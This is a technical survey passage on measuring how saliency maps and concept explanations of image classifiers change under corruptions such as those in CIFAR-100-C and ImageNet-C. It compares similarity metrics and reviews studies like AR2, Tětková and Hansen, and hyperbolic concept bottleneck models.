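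The measures can also rank explanation methods differently. Repetto and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM++, which marks broad regions, on JPEG-compressed photographs of skin lesions. For a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ was more stable by SSIM (0.78 against 0.61) and by agreement (0.83 against 0.77), but SmoothGrad had the smaller distance (9.6 against 25.9). Distance adds up over all pixels, so it can be large for a map that marks a large area strongly, even if the relative change is modest.

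### Comparing two sets of concepts

For a concept bottleneck model, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses Jaccard similarity between the set of active concepts in the clean image, $S$, and in the corrupted image, $S'$:

$$J(S,S')=\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}$$

One can also compare the concept scores directly, for example by the distance between them. For the fox classifier's photograph B, whose active concepts stayed the same while the answer changed, Jaccard similarity is 1 but the distance is 0.42. If "tail" instead falls just below the cut-off while fur and ears stay active, the distance is only 0.02, but Jaccard similarity drops to 0.67. Jaccard similarity doesn't reflect any score change that stays on one side of the cut-off, and it overstates small changes that cross it.

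Both measures leave out how much each concept matters to the answer. A large change in the "whiskers" score is irrelevant if the final step gives whiskers no weight for the predicted class. Multiplying each score by its weight before taking the distance would correct this. The measures also don't account for similarity between concepts, so replacing "tail" with "long tail" counts as much as replacing it with "wheels".

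*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) compares two sets of yes-or-no concepts by the share of entries that match. This counts every concept absent from both sets as a match. With 613 concepts, the number that *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses for CIFAR-100, two sets of 20 concepts with none in common still match on 573 entries, or 93%. Their Jaccard similarity is 0, which describes the result better.

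### How similar are unrelated explanations?

Jaccard similarity has a different problem: its chance level rises with the number of active concepts. Suppose a model has $N$ concepts and activates $m$ of them at random for each image. A given concept from the first set is in the second with probability $m/N$, so the two sets share $m^2/N$ concepts on average. Dividing by the size of the union gives approximately:

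$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{m^2/N}{2m-m^2/N}=\frac{m}{2N-m}$$

With $N=613$, two random sets of 300 concepts share about 147 and have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.32. Two random sets of 20 share fewer than one concept on average, and their similarity is about 0.02. A measured similarity of 0.40 is therefore not far above chance for sets of 300, where it corresponds to about 171 shared concepts, but far above chance for sets of 20, where it corresponds to about 11.

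The two sets must also be of similar size. If a corruption switches off half of 40 active concepts and adds no new ones, the similarity is 0.50. If it replaces that half with 20 new concepts, the similarity is 0.33. To compare two models fairly, *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* sets a cut-off for the baseline model so that both have the same average number of active concepts.

A Jaccard result needs a baseline between different images as well as matched set sizes, because real concept sets aren't random. Suppose 10 of a model's 20 active concepts, such as "an animal" or "outdoors", are active for nearly every photograph. Almost any two pictures then share those ten, so their similarity is at least 10/30, or 0.33, instead of the 0.02 expected for random sets. The similarity between clean images of different objects gives a baseline, and the similarity between different photographs of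 the same class gives a stricter one. If the concepts for a foggy picture of a seal are no closer to those of the clean original than to those of another seal, the explanation has lost everything specific to that picture.

The overlap between two saliency maps should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Tětková and Hansen compared the 1,000 most important pixels of ImageNet photographs. At 224 by 224 pixels, two random choices of 1,000 overlap by about 2%. A CIFAR image has only 1,024 pixels, so any two choices of 1,000 overlap by at least 97.6%, and the measure would be useless. About 20 pixels would be the same fraction of a CIFAR image.

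There is also a ceiling below 1 for explanation methods that use random sampling, because they can give different results for the same image. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from tables of data and treated each feature's score as a distribution. They measure how well two features can be told apart by one minus the overlap of their distributions, a version of Jaccard distance for curves. If both are bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $\Delta$ apart, this is:

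$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Two features whose averages are two standard deviations apart have $d=0.81$. If the averages are half a standard deviation apart, $d$ is 0.33, and the order of the two features may reverse on the next run. Conti and colleagues then find the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features in the ranking remain distinguishable. A top-$k$ overlap with a larger $k$ would partly measure the method's own randomness.

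A similarity score is easier to interpret with a floor and a ceiling. If explanations for different images have a similarity of 0.3 and explanations from two runs on the same image have a similarity of 0.9, then a score of 0.6 between explanations for clean and corrupted images is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

### When the corruption moves the object

Changing the brightness leaves the object in place, so the two maps should agree pixel by pixel. Elastic distortion moves parts of the object, and zoom blur smears it outwards. If a beaver's tail moves two pixels to the left, the map should move with it, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison would count this as instability. In the five-pixel example, a shift of one pixel reduced the correlation to about zero.

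Crabbé and van der Schaar give the formal version. If $g$ is a change to the image that doesn't affect the model's answer and $e$ is the explanation method, then:

$$\text{invariance: } e(g(x))=e(x),\qquad \text{equivariance: } e(g(x))=g(e(x))$$

A set of concepts should be invariant, meaning it stays the same when the image is moved, because a fox still has a tail wherever it appears. A saliency map should be equivariant, meaning it moves in the same way as the image. The score measures how similar the explanation of the changed image is to the expected explanation, averaged over many changes. Corruptions only partly fit this scheme, because it assumes changes that can be undone without losing information, and a blur can't be undone completely.

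For rotation, scaling and sideways shifts, Tětková and Hansen applied the same transformation to the clean image's explanation map before comparing the maps, and left out the parts of the picture that weren't visible in both versions. For brightness, hue and saturation, they compared the maps without transforming them.

On CIFAR-100-C, zoom blur is easier to account for than elastic distortion, because a researcher can apply the same enlargements and averaging to the clean image's explanation map. Elastic distortion uses random shifts, which the released files don't include. A researcher can estimate them by matching each corrupted image to its clean original, or make new elastic images and save the shifts, but the new images would differ from the standard test set. If neither is practical, the smoothed agreement score is at least less sensitive to small movements.

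### Dividing by the change in the image or the output

A large change in the explanation is less surprising if the image or the model's output also changed a lot. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define relative input stability (RIS) and relative output stability (ROS):

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)},\qquad \mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max\!\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

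Here $e_x$ is the explanation of image $x$, and $h(x)$ is the list of class scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The altered copies $x'$ must have the same predicted class as $x$. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The fractions inside the bars are computed pixel by pixel, so they give relative changes. Despite the names, a higher value means a *less* stable explanation.

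Suppose an explanation map gives two regions values of 0.5 and 0.2. After a small change to the image, it gives them 0.4 and 0.3. The relative changes are 20% and 50%, and their Euclidean norm is 0.54. If the class scores changed by 0.5, the ratio of the explanation's change to the scores' change is 1.1. If the scores changed by only 0.05, the ratio is 10.8, because the explanation changed although the model's output hardly did.

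SSIM and ROS can therefore lead to different conclusions about adversarial training. They did in the tests by Bhusal and colleagues, where adversarial training raised the ROS of gradient maps on CIFAR-10 from 2.33 to 2.55.

Relative changes are very sensitive to faint pixels. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10, twenty times that of the region that went from 0.2 to 0.3, though the change would be invisible on the map. The ratios also suit strong corruptions poorly, because Agarwal and colleagues designed them for tiny alterations. If fog changes the pixel values three times as much as noise does, and the map twice as much, fog gets the better RIS. On CIFAR-100-C, these ratios should accompany the plain change in the explanation, not replace it.

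Tětková and Hansen compare the stability of explanations and predictions by strengthening an alteration step by step and drawing two curves, one for the probability of the correct class and one for the correlation between the explanation maps. They shift both curves to start at 1, then divide the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. Areas of 0.45 and 0.90, for example, give a ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the explanation was less stable than the prediction, but this threshold is only a convention, because a correlation of 0.5 and a halved probability aren't equal amounts of damage.

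### Why stability needs a faithfulness test

A method that always marks the centre of the picture gets a perfect score on all of these measures, with a correlation, overlap and SSIM of 1 and an RIS and ROS of 0. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that a constant explanation also scores zero on the paper's own measure, the largest change in an explanation within a small neighbourhood of the image. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that making an explanation less sensitive can also make it less faithful, but the 2019 paper shows that the right kind of smoothing can make it both less sensitive and more faithful.

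Pixel flipping is a common test of faithfulness. In Tětková and Hansen's version, it works like this:

1. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and rank its pixels by their scores in the saliency map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with black.
3. Run the model again and divide the new probability of the correct class by the original one.
4. Continue down the ranking until 20% of the pixels are black, about 205 in a CIFAR image.
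5. Plot the results as a curve and measure the area above it, as a share of the whole plot.

If the map marks what the model uses, the probability should fall quickly. Suppose the remaining probability is 100%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% after blackening 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the pixels in the map's order. The area above the curve is 0.54. If a random order gives 100%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 80%, its area is 0.10, so the pixels the map ranks highest matter far more than average.

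The random order is essential because blackening pixels also makes the image unusual. Scattered black pixels look much like impulse noise, so a network that handles impulse noise badly may lose confidence regardless of which pixels the map marks. Bhusal and colleagues reduce this problem by filling each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels.

A random order may be too easy to beat, since objects tend to be near the centre. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) also compares each map with a central blob and with the edges in the picture, neither of which depends on the model. The paper tests explanations of a program that detects AI-generated photographs. On an early version, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map beat a random one. On a better version, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one for edited photographs,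 and 8 did for fully generated ones. A method's faithfulness on one model is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness on another, and the authors add that passing the test doesn't prove a map faithful.

For corruption tests, it makes sense to flip pixels in both the clean and the corrupted image, each in the order of its own map, and then to repeat the test on the corrupted image using the clean image's map. If the clean image's map lowers the probability just as fast as the corrupted image's own map, the model is probably still using much the same evidence, and the explanation method is the likelier source of the change. If the corrupted image's own map lowers it much faster, the model is probably using different evidence.

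### Reporting predictions and explanations together

In *TriGuard*, Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) report accuracy, error under attack and "attribution drift" for 15 combinations of network and dataset. Drift is the distance between two attribution maps of the *same* image, one made with a black reference image and the other with a blurred one, so it measures sensitivity to a setting of the explanation method, not to corruption. They found no correlation between drift and error under attack, but 11 of the 15 errors were below 2%, so there was little variation in error to correlate with drift.

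Averages for whole models also can't show whether the explanation changed on the images where the prediction did. That takes a count of images, separately for each corruption type and severity. The numbers in this table are invented, for 10,000 images in fog at severity 3:

| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction kept | 5,200 | 1,800 | 7,000 |
| Prediction changed | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
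| Total | 6,100 | 3,900 | 10,000 |

Prediction stability is 70%, and the explanation stayed the same for 61% of the images. Of the images that kept their prediction, 26% have a new explanation. Another model could have the same totals if, out of 10,000 images, 4,000 kept both their prediction and their explanation, 3,000 kept only the prediction, 2,100 kept only the explanation, and 900 kept neither. Its explanation would then have changed on 43% of the images that kept their prediction.

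Counting changed explanations requires a cut-off, and the result can depend heavily on which one is chosen. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis, added faint noise to 3,000 images and classed the 24.8% of maps with an SSIM below 0.7 as unstable. The median SSIM was 0.766, so a cut-off at that value would have raised the share to 50%. Researchers should choose the cut-off in advance, based on how similar maps are for different images and across repeated runs, and also report the average similarity.

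Many studies include only correctly classified images. Tětková and Hansen used 391 of 500 images for their main network, and Bhusal and colleagues used only images that all three of their networks classified correctly. This avoids comparing maps that explain different answers, such as "otter" and "seal", but it also leaves out the mistakes, where a user may need the explanation most. If 1,200 of the 7,000 kept predictions in the table were the same wrong label before and after corruption, counting only images classified correctly both times would leave 5,800 and discard 42% of the test.

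Filtering out misclassified images can reverse a trend. In another invented example, a model correctly classifies 50 easy and 50 hard images at severity 1, and the average similarity of their explanations is 0.9 for the easy images and 0.5 for the hard ones. At severity 5, these averages fall to 0.8 and 0.3. The model still classifies all the easy images correctly, but only 5 of the hard ones. The average over correctly classified images rises from 0.70 to 0.75, although explanations became less stable in both groups. Averaging over the same images at every severity, whether or not the model still classifies them correctly, avoids this error.

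## What happens to saliency maps when images are altered?

Altering an image usually changes its saliency map more than the model's prediction, but how much more depends heavily on the explanation method. Very few researchers have measured saliency maps on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C, so most of the evidence comes from alterations that resemble the benchmark's corruptions.

### Everyday changes to photographs

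Tětková and Hansen altered ImageNet photographs in six ways. They changed brightness, hue and saturation, which leaves the object in place, and they also rotated, scaled and shifted the images sideways, which moves it. For each alteration, they chose a range wide enough that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end, so most of the alterations were mild.

They compared eight explanation methods:

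- Gradients show how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the result by the change in each pixel.
- Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution trace the score back through the network much as a gradient does, but drop negative signals on the way.
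- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the last layer, then passes each share back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Tětková and Hansen tested three sets of rules for dividing it.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Each number is the stability of the saliency map divided by the stability of the prediction, so a value below 1 means the prediction was more stable than the map.

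| Method | Brightness | Saturation | Hue | Rotation | Shift | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.122 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.443 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.120 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.229 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.005 | 0.994 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.866 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.437 |
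| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.038 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.834 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.512 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 0.972 | 1.006 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.722 |

The prediction was steadier than the saliency map in 42 of the 48 combinations. On average, every saliency method did worse with changes that move the object than with other changes, even though Tětková and Hansen moved the clean image's map in the same way before comparing. Some of this loss may come from the comparison itself, because a plain gradient map is finely speckled, and misaligning two such maps by one pixel can remove most of their correlation.

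Guided Backpropagation looks best in this table, but both it and Deconvolution scored low on faithfulness in the pixel-flipping test. Tětková and Hansen cite earlier work showing that both methods partly reconstruct the image and depend little on the network. This would also explain their stability, since changing a photograph's brightness leaves its outlines in place. The three LRP versions produced fairly stable maps and scored well on faithfulness.

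Kuturin and colleagues tested three gradient-based saliency methods on their detector of AI-generated images. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the images reordered the importance of the pixels almost arbitrarily. The saliency maps were also no better than a constant map at predicting how the output would change when pixels were altered.

Training on altered images didn't close the gap between maps and predictions. Tětková and Hansen trained one ResNet-50 with a wide range of random alterations and another with only crops, flips and erased patches. Under changes in brightness, the two networks had almost the same ratio. The wider range of alterations could still have helped, because the ratio stays the same if training stabilizes the map and the prediction equally.

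These results apply only partly to the benchmark. Brightness is the only one of the six changes that is also among the benchmark's fifteen corruptions, and the benchmark only brightens images, while Tětková and Hansen also darkened them. They didn't test noise, blur or compression.

### Do maps change most where accuracy falls?

Repetto and colleagues tested lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise, which are closer to the benchmark's corruptions. They used skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with eight networks and ten explanation methods. The next table shows their results for four of the networks on the skin photographs. The first number in each pair is accuracy in per cent, and the second is the SSIM between the Grad-CAM++ maps for the clean and corrupted images.

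| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 / 0.95 | 77 / 0.78 | 73 / 0.78 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92 | 91 / 0.95 | 74 / 0.74 | 75 / 0.76 |
| VGG-16 | 91 | 91 / 0.89 | 73 / 0.69 | 72 / 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt | 93 | 93 / 0.58 | 83 / 0.58 | 75 / 0.45 |

For the first three networks, accuracy and map similarity fell together. Lower contrast hardly affected either, while JPEG compression and speckle noise reduced both. Some change in the maps is expected, because the averages cover all test images, including those where the network changed its answer and the map therefore explains a different class.

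This pattern does not hold across networks. ConvNeXt lost no accuracy under lower contrast and kept the most accuracy under JPEG compression, yet its Grad-CAM++ maps changed the most under all three corruptions. A hospital that chose ConvNeXt because its predictions were the most robust would also have got the least stable maps.

The results differed again with SmoothGrad, where ConvNeXt's maps were the most stable of the four under lower contrast, with an SSIM of 0.82. ResNet-50's maps had an SSIM of 0.62 under lower contrast and 0.61 under both other corruptions, although its accuracy ranged from 90% to 73%. Because SmoothGrad is random, 0.62 may be close to the highest SSIM these maps can reach, but checking this would require comparing repeated runs on the same image.

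Repetto and colleagues conclude that natural noise can change explanations considerably even when predictions remain stable. The ConvNeXt results support this, but a ResNet-50's predictions and Grad-CAM++ explanations both remained stable under lower contrast.

How much a saliency map changes also depends on the type of corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis from blood smears, reports that a network's Grad-CAM maps stayed fairly steady under severe blur. Severe Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which is similar to impulse noise, substantially shifted the regions the maps highlighted.

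An explanation can also stay stable while accuracy falls. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), Gaussian noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.28 points, to 89.85%, but the importance ranking of the image patches did not change. The rank correlation was 1.00, and the same eight patches stayed at the top. The noise was very weak, though. Its standard deviation was 0.10 on rescaled pixel values, or about 0.02 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which is half the mildest level in CIFAR-10-C. The ranking also matched perfectly at every noise level, which suggests that it summarises many images and could hide changes in individual ones.

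### Separating changed maps from changed answers

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares saliency maps only for images whose predicted class stayed the same after alteration. It tests rotation, a sideways shift, brightness changes, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. The score is the average of three measures: SSIM, a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard similarity of the 100 highest map values.

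On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored above 0.85 under noise for all four networks, according to a supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy (2026). LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes, scored between 0.47 and 0.57. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, between severities 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. The coarseness of Grad-CAM maps probably helps, because noise that varies from pixel to pixel partly averages out within a large region.

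The results for brightness and JPEG compression are much less reliable. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that on average only 0.8% of images kept their predicted class after brightening and 1.0% after compression. The highest figures for any combination of network and dataset were 9.0% and 11.7%. These figures are hard to believe because a standard ResNet-50 correctly labels about 76% of clean ImageNet images and 68% of the same images with the brightness corruption, so at least 44% must keep their predicted class.

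The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that, on average across the five alterations, 63.3% of predictions on ImageNet were unchanged, but even the highest rates listed for each alteration average only about 41%. The experiment or the tables probably contain an error. The warning that up to 99% of pairs involve a changed prediction therefore needs checking, although it is still sound to separate those pairs from the ones with unchanged predictions.

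Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, use both groups instead of discarding one. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by their average score in the map and compare the rankings before and after the alteration. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, gives the top of the ranking the most weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d},\qquad p=0.9$$

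$A_d$ and $B_d$ are the $d$ highest-ranked regions in the two maps. Sarkar and colleagues use their overlap to calculate two scores. Consistency is the median overlap for images that keep their predicted class. Responsiveness is the probability that an image whose class changed has a lower overlap than an image whose class stayed the same. A responsiveness of 0.5 means that overlap is no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups, and 1 means that overlap is always lower for images whose class changed.

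The final score is consistency multiplied by responsiveness. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a responsiveness of 0.6 scores 0.54. A constant map has perfect consistency, but its responsiveness is 0.5, so it can't score above 0.5.

The study tested six methods from the Grad-CAM family on four networks, with 1,000 images from each of five datasets. The alterations included several kinds of noise, blur and JPEG compression, and the methods differed considerably in their sensitivity to noise. One objection to the score is that it penalizes a map for staying the same when the label changes, even though a label can change for good reason while the important regions stay the same. For example, a network that switches from "fox" to "raccoon" may still be relying on the face.

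### Tests on the benchmark images

The corruption benchmarks have produced very little direct evidence about saliency maps. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) appears to contain the only published measurement of saliency-map stability across the ImageNet-C corruptions. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for CIFAR-100-C, with results for each corruption type and severity. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports stability results on CIFAR-100-C, but for concepts rather than saliency maps.

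Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez used LIME to explain an Inception-V3 network. LIME works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar colour.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches hidden.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the class probability.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability from the visible patches. The weight of each patch is its importance.

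The study used 70 photographs and all nineteen corruption types. It included only pairs of clean and corrupted images for which the network predicted the same top two classes, to avoid comparing explanations of different answers. This left 2,171 of 6,650 possible pairs. About half of the pairs qualified at severity 1, but only 16% did at severity 5. Only three pairs remained for glass blur at severity 5, so the study provides almost no evidence about the strongest corruptions.

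The explanations often differed even within these pairs. One cause is LIME itself, because a corruption can change how its first step divides the picture. For example, noise may break up the outline of a fence, so LIME scores a different set of patches. The explanation then changes even if the network uses the same evidence.

Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez tried to reduce this instability by changing the fourth step. Standard LIME gives a copy more weight if fewer patches are hidden. They instead weighted copies by how similar to the original they would look to a person, as estimated by one of two models of human vision. The average squared distance between clean and corrupted explanations fell by more than a third, from 1,181 to 739 with one model and 756 with the other, but the distances varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 700 to 1,000. A weighting that made all importance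 scores smaller would also reduce the distance, and the paper has no faithfulness test that could rule this out.

Other benchmark studies use saliency maps mainly as illustrations. *Family Matters* (2025) studies adaptation methods that hide parts of the test images, and shows Grad-CAM maps under defocus blur and Gaussian noise. The maps stayed on the object when the method hid whole patches. When it removed fine detail instead, the map under Gaussian noise looked almost like noise. The paper says the maps broadly match the ranking of the methods by error, but it describes them only qualitatively. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME explanations in training and reports accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations became more stable.

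*Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, part of the documentation for the robustness-testing toolkit nrtk, calls the link between saliency maps and robustness to natural changes "currently unclear". The published evidence also leaves the link unclear.

### Training a network to keep its maps

If unstable maps and lost accuracy have a common cause, steadying the maps might also improve accuracy. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They used class activation maps, which show how strongly each part of the image supports a class:

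$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(i,j)$$

Here $f_k(i,j)$ is the response of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer at position $(i,j)$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$.

In ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues saw saliency maps shift or break up under corruption. They write that these shifts "strongly correlate" with lost accuracy, but give no correlation coefficient. A correlation across severities would be weak evidence anyway, because stronger corruption can change maps and cause errors independently. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) studies how a network's internal states drift on CIFAR-100-C. Drift and error both tend to grow with severity, so the study also tests whether they are linked when severity is held fixed. Nobody seems to have run this test for saliency maps.

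AR2 alternates between two training steps. One adjusts the network so that its maps for both the clean and the corrupted image match the original network's map for the clean image. The other is ordinary training on labelled clean and corrupted images. The table gives the mean corruption error in per cent for a ResNet-34. The "fine-tuning" row shows AR2 without the map-matching step.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
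|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 69.2 |
| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.4 |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 |

On ImageNet-C, AR2 scored 54.0% with a ResNet-50, compared with 64.1% for AugMix. These scores are relative to a reference network, so they aren't comparable with the plain average errors that most papers report for CIFAR-100-C.

The comparison with AugMix is uneven. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the fifteen corruptions, using that corruption at severity 3, and then tested the network on the same corruption. AugMix used one network, trained without any of the test corruptions. Some of AR2's benefit did carry over to other corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, repairing a network for one corruption raised its error on another in only 7 of 210 cases.

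Fine-tuning is the more useful comparison because it uses the same corrupted images. Matching the maps lowered the error score on CIFAR-100-C by 20.5 points more than fine-tuning did. But the fine-tuned networks did surprisingly badly. Training on Gaussian noise reduced their corruption error under that noise only from 112.9% to 105.9%, while Rusak and colleagues doubled a network's accuracy under Gaussian noise by training on it. Better-tuned training might have narrowed the gap.

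AR2 supports a link between the two kinds of robustness, but part of that link follows from the definition of the map. In a ResNet, the score for a class is the average of its class activation map plus a constant:

$$z_c=b_c+\text{average of }M_c(i,j)\text{ over all positions}$$

Suppose a map has four positions with the values 8, 4, 0 and 0. Their average is 3. If the network produces the same map for the corrupted image, the class score must also stay the same. Matching the maps of the leading classes therefore trains the network to keep its class scores unchanged, much as AugMix's consistency term does for class probabilities.

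A stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. A map with the values 0, 0, 4 and 8 also averages 3, so the score can stay the same while the important region moves to the opposite corner. For this kind of map, the guarantee is only that the prediction is stable if the explanation of every class is stable. Other maps, such as plain gradients, have no guarantee in either direction.

### What adversarial training does to the maps

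Bhusal and colleagues compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing step. The smoothing step blurs the network's feature maps after an early layer and adds the result to the unblurred maps. This should damp the small, rapid fluctuations that make gradients unstable.

By SSIM, adversarial training steadied gradient maps under Gaussian noise, and smoothing steadied them further. Relative output stability (ROS) gave a different result. Lower values are better:

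| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three datasets. Smoothing restored much of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

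Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 with standard training to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. The students preferred the cleaner maps, but they couldn't see what the network had used, so their trust isn't evidence that the maps were faithful. In a separate test that removed important pixels, the smoothed networks' gradient maps were at least as faithful as the standard networks' maps.

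Gaussian noise is a favourable test for adversarial training, which raised accuracy under noise but lowered it under fog in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Fog would therefore be a better test of whether robust predictions and robust saliency maps go together. If adversarial training made the maps more stable in fog but the predictions less accurate, it would clearly show that they don't always do so.

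### Can the two kinds of robustness come apart under attack?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, studied attacks on both a model's predictions and its saliency maps. Their attack on the maps changes one image almost invisibly so that its saliency map resembles that of a second image. They measure explanation robustness as the squared distance between the two maps after the attack, so a large distance means that the attack failed.

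At first, both kinds of robustness rose together. As Chen and colleagues gave adversarial examples more weight in training, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 34.9%, and the remaining distance between the maps nearly doubled.

They then tried to change one without the other by adding a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the saliency map under random noise. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Distances are in units of $10^{-7}$, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

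| Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of distance removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 61 |
| Adversarial | 15.7 | 33.5 | 22.6 | 32 |
| Adversarial, map changes penalised | 15.2 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 34 |
| Adversarial, map changes rewarded | 15.9 | 35.5 | 24.3 | 32 |

The three adversarially trained networks were almost equally accurate under attack, but the remaining distance was nearly twice as large for one as for another. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not inherently linked.

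The distance measure makes this conclusion doubtful. A method that gives every image the same map would have a distance of zero and count as completely unprotected, even though no attack could change its maps. Penalising map changes may have had a milder effect of the same kind, since the maps of different images were already closer together before the attack.

The share of the distance that the attack removed is less sensitive to this problem. By that measure, the three adversarially trained networks were about equally robust, and the standard network was almost twice as easy to manipulate. This is consistent with a link between the two kinds of robustness. The results for a smaller network are less clear, with shares of 39%, 34%, 27% and 33% in the same order.

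Even a convincing result under attack would be weak evidence about ordinary corruptions, which don't target a particular network's map. Robustness to one also doesn't imply robustness to the other, as Chun and colleagues' results with adversarial logit pairing showed for predictions. An attack can show that a map and a prediction don't always change together, but not how often one changes without the other in fog. One could measure that by comparing the maps of networks with equal accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, using the same corrupted images, one severity at a time.

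## What happens to concept explanations on CIFAR-100-C?

Concept explanations, unlike saliency maps, have been tested directly for stability on CIFAR-100-C. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (May 2026), Daniel Uyterlinde, Swasti Mishra and Pascal Mettes compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a new kind. Even mild corruption changed many of the ordinary model's active concepts, while the new model kept far more of its own. Part of that difference may come from how the two models activate concepts.

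### Two ways to activate a concept

Both models start from a vision-language model, a network trained on captioned pictures. It turns each picture or phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), and matching pictures and phrases get similar vectors. The concepts are short phrases that GPT-3, a language model, produced by listing each class's important features, its broader categories and the things people often see around it. Removing near-duplicates and very general terms left 613 concepts for CIFAR-100.

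The ordinary model scores a concept by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(z,c)=\frac{z\cdot c}{\|z\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here $z$ is the image's vector and $c$ is the concept's. If the image is at (3, 4) and "tail" is at (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "wheels" is at (4, −3), its similarity to the image is 0. Every concept gets a score, so we have to choose a cut-off above which a concept counts as active.

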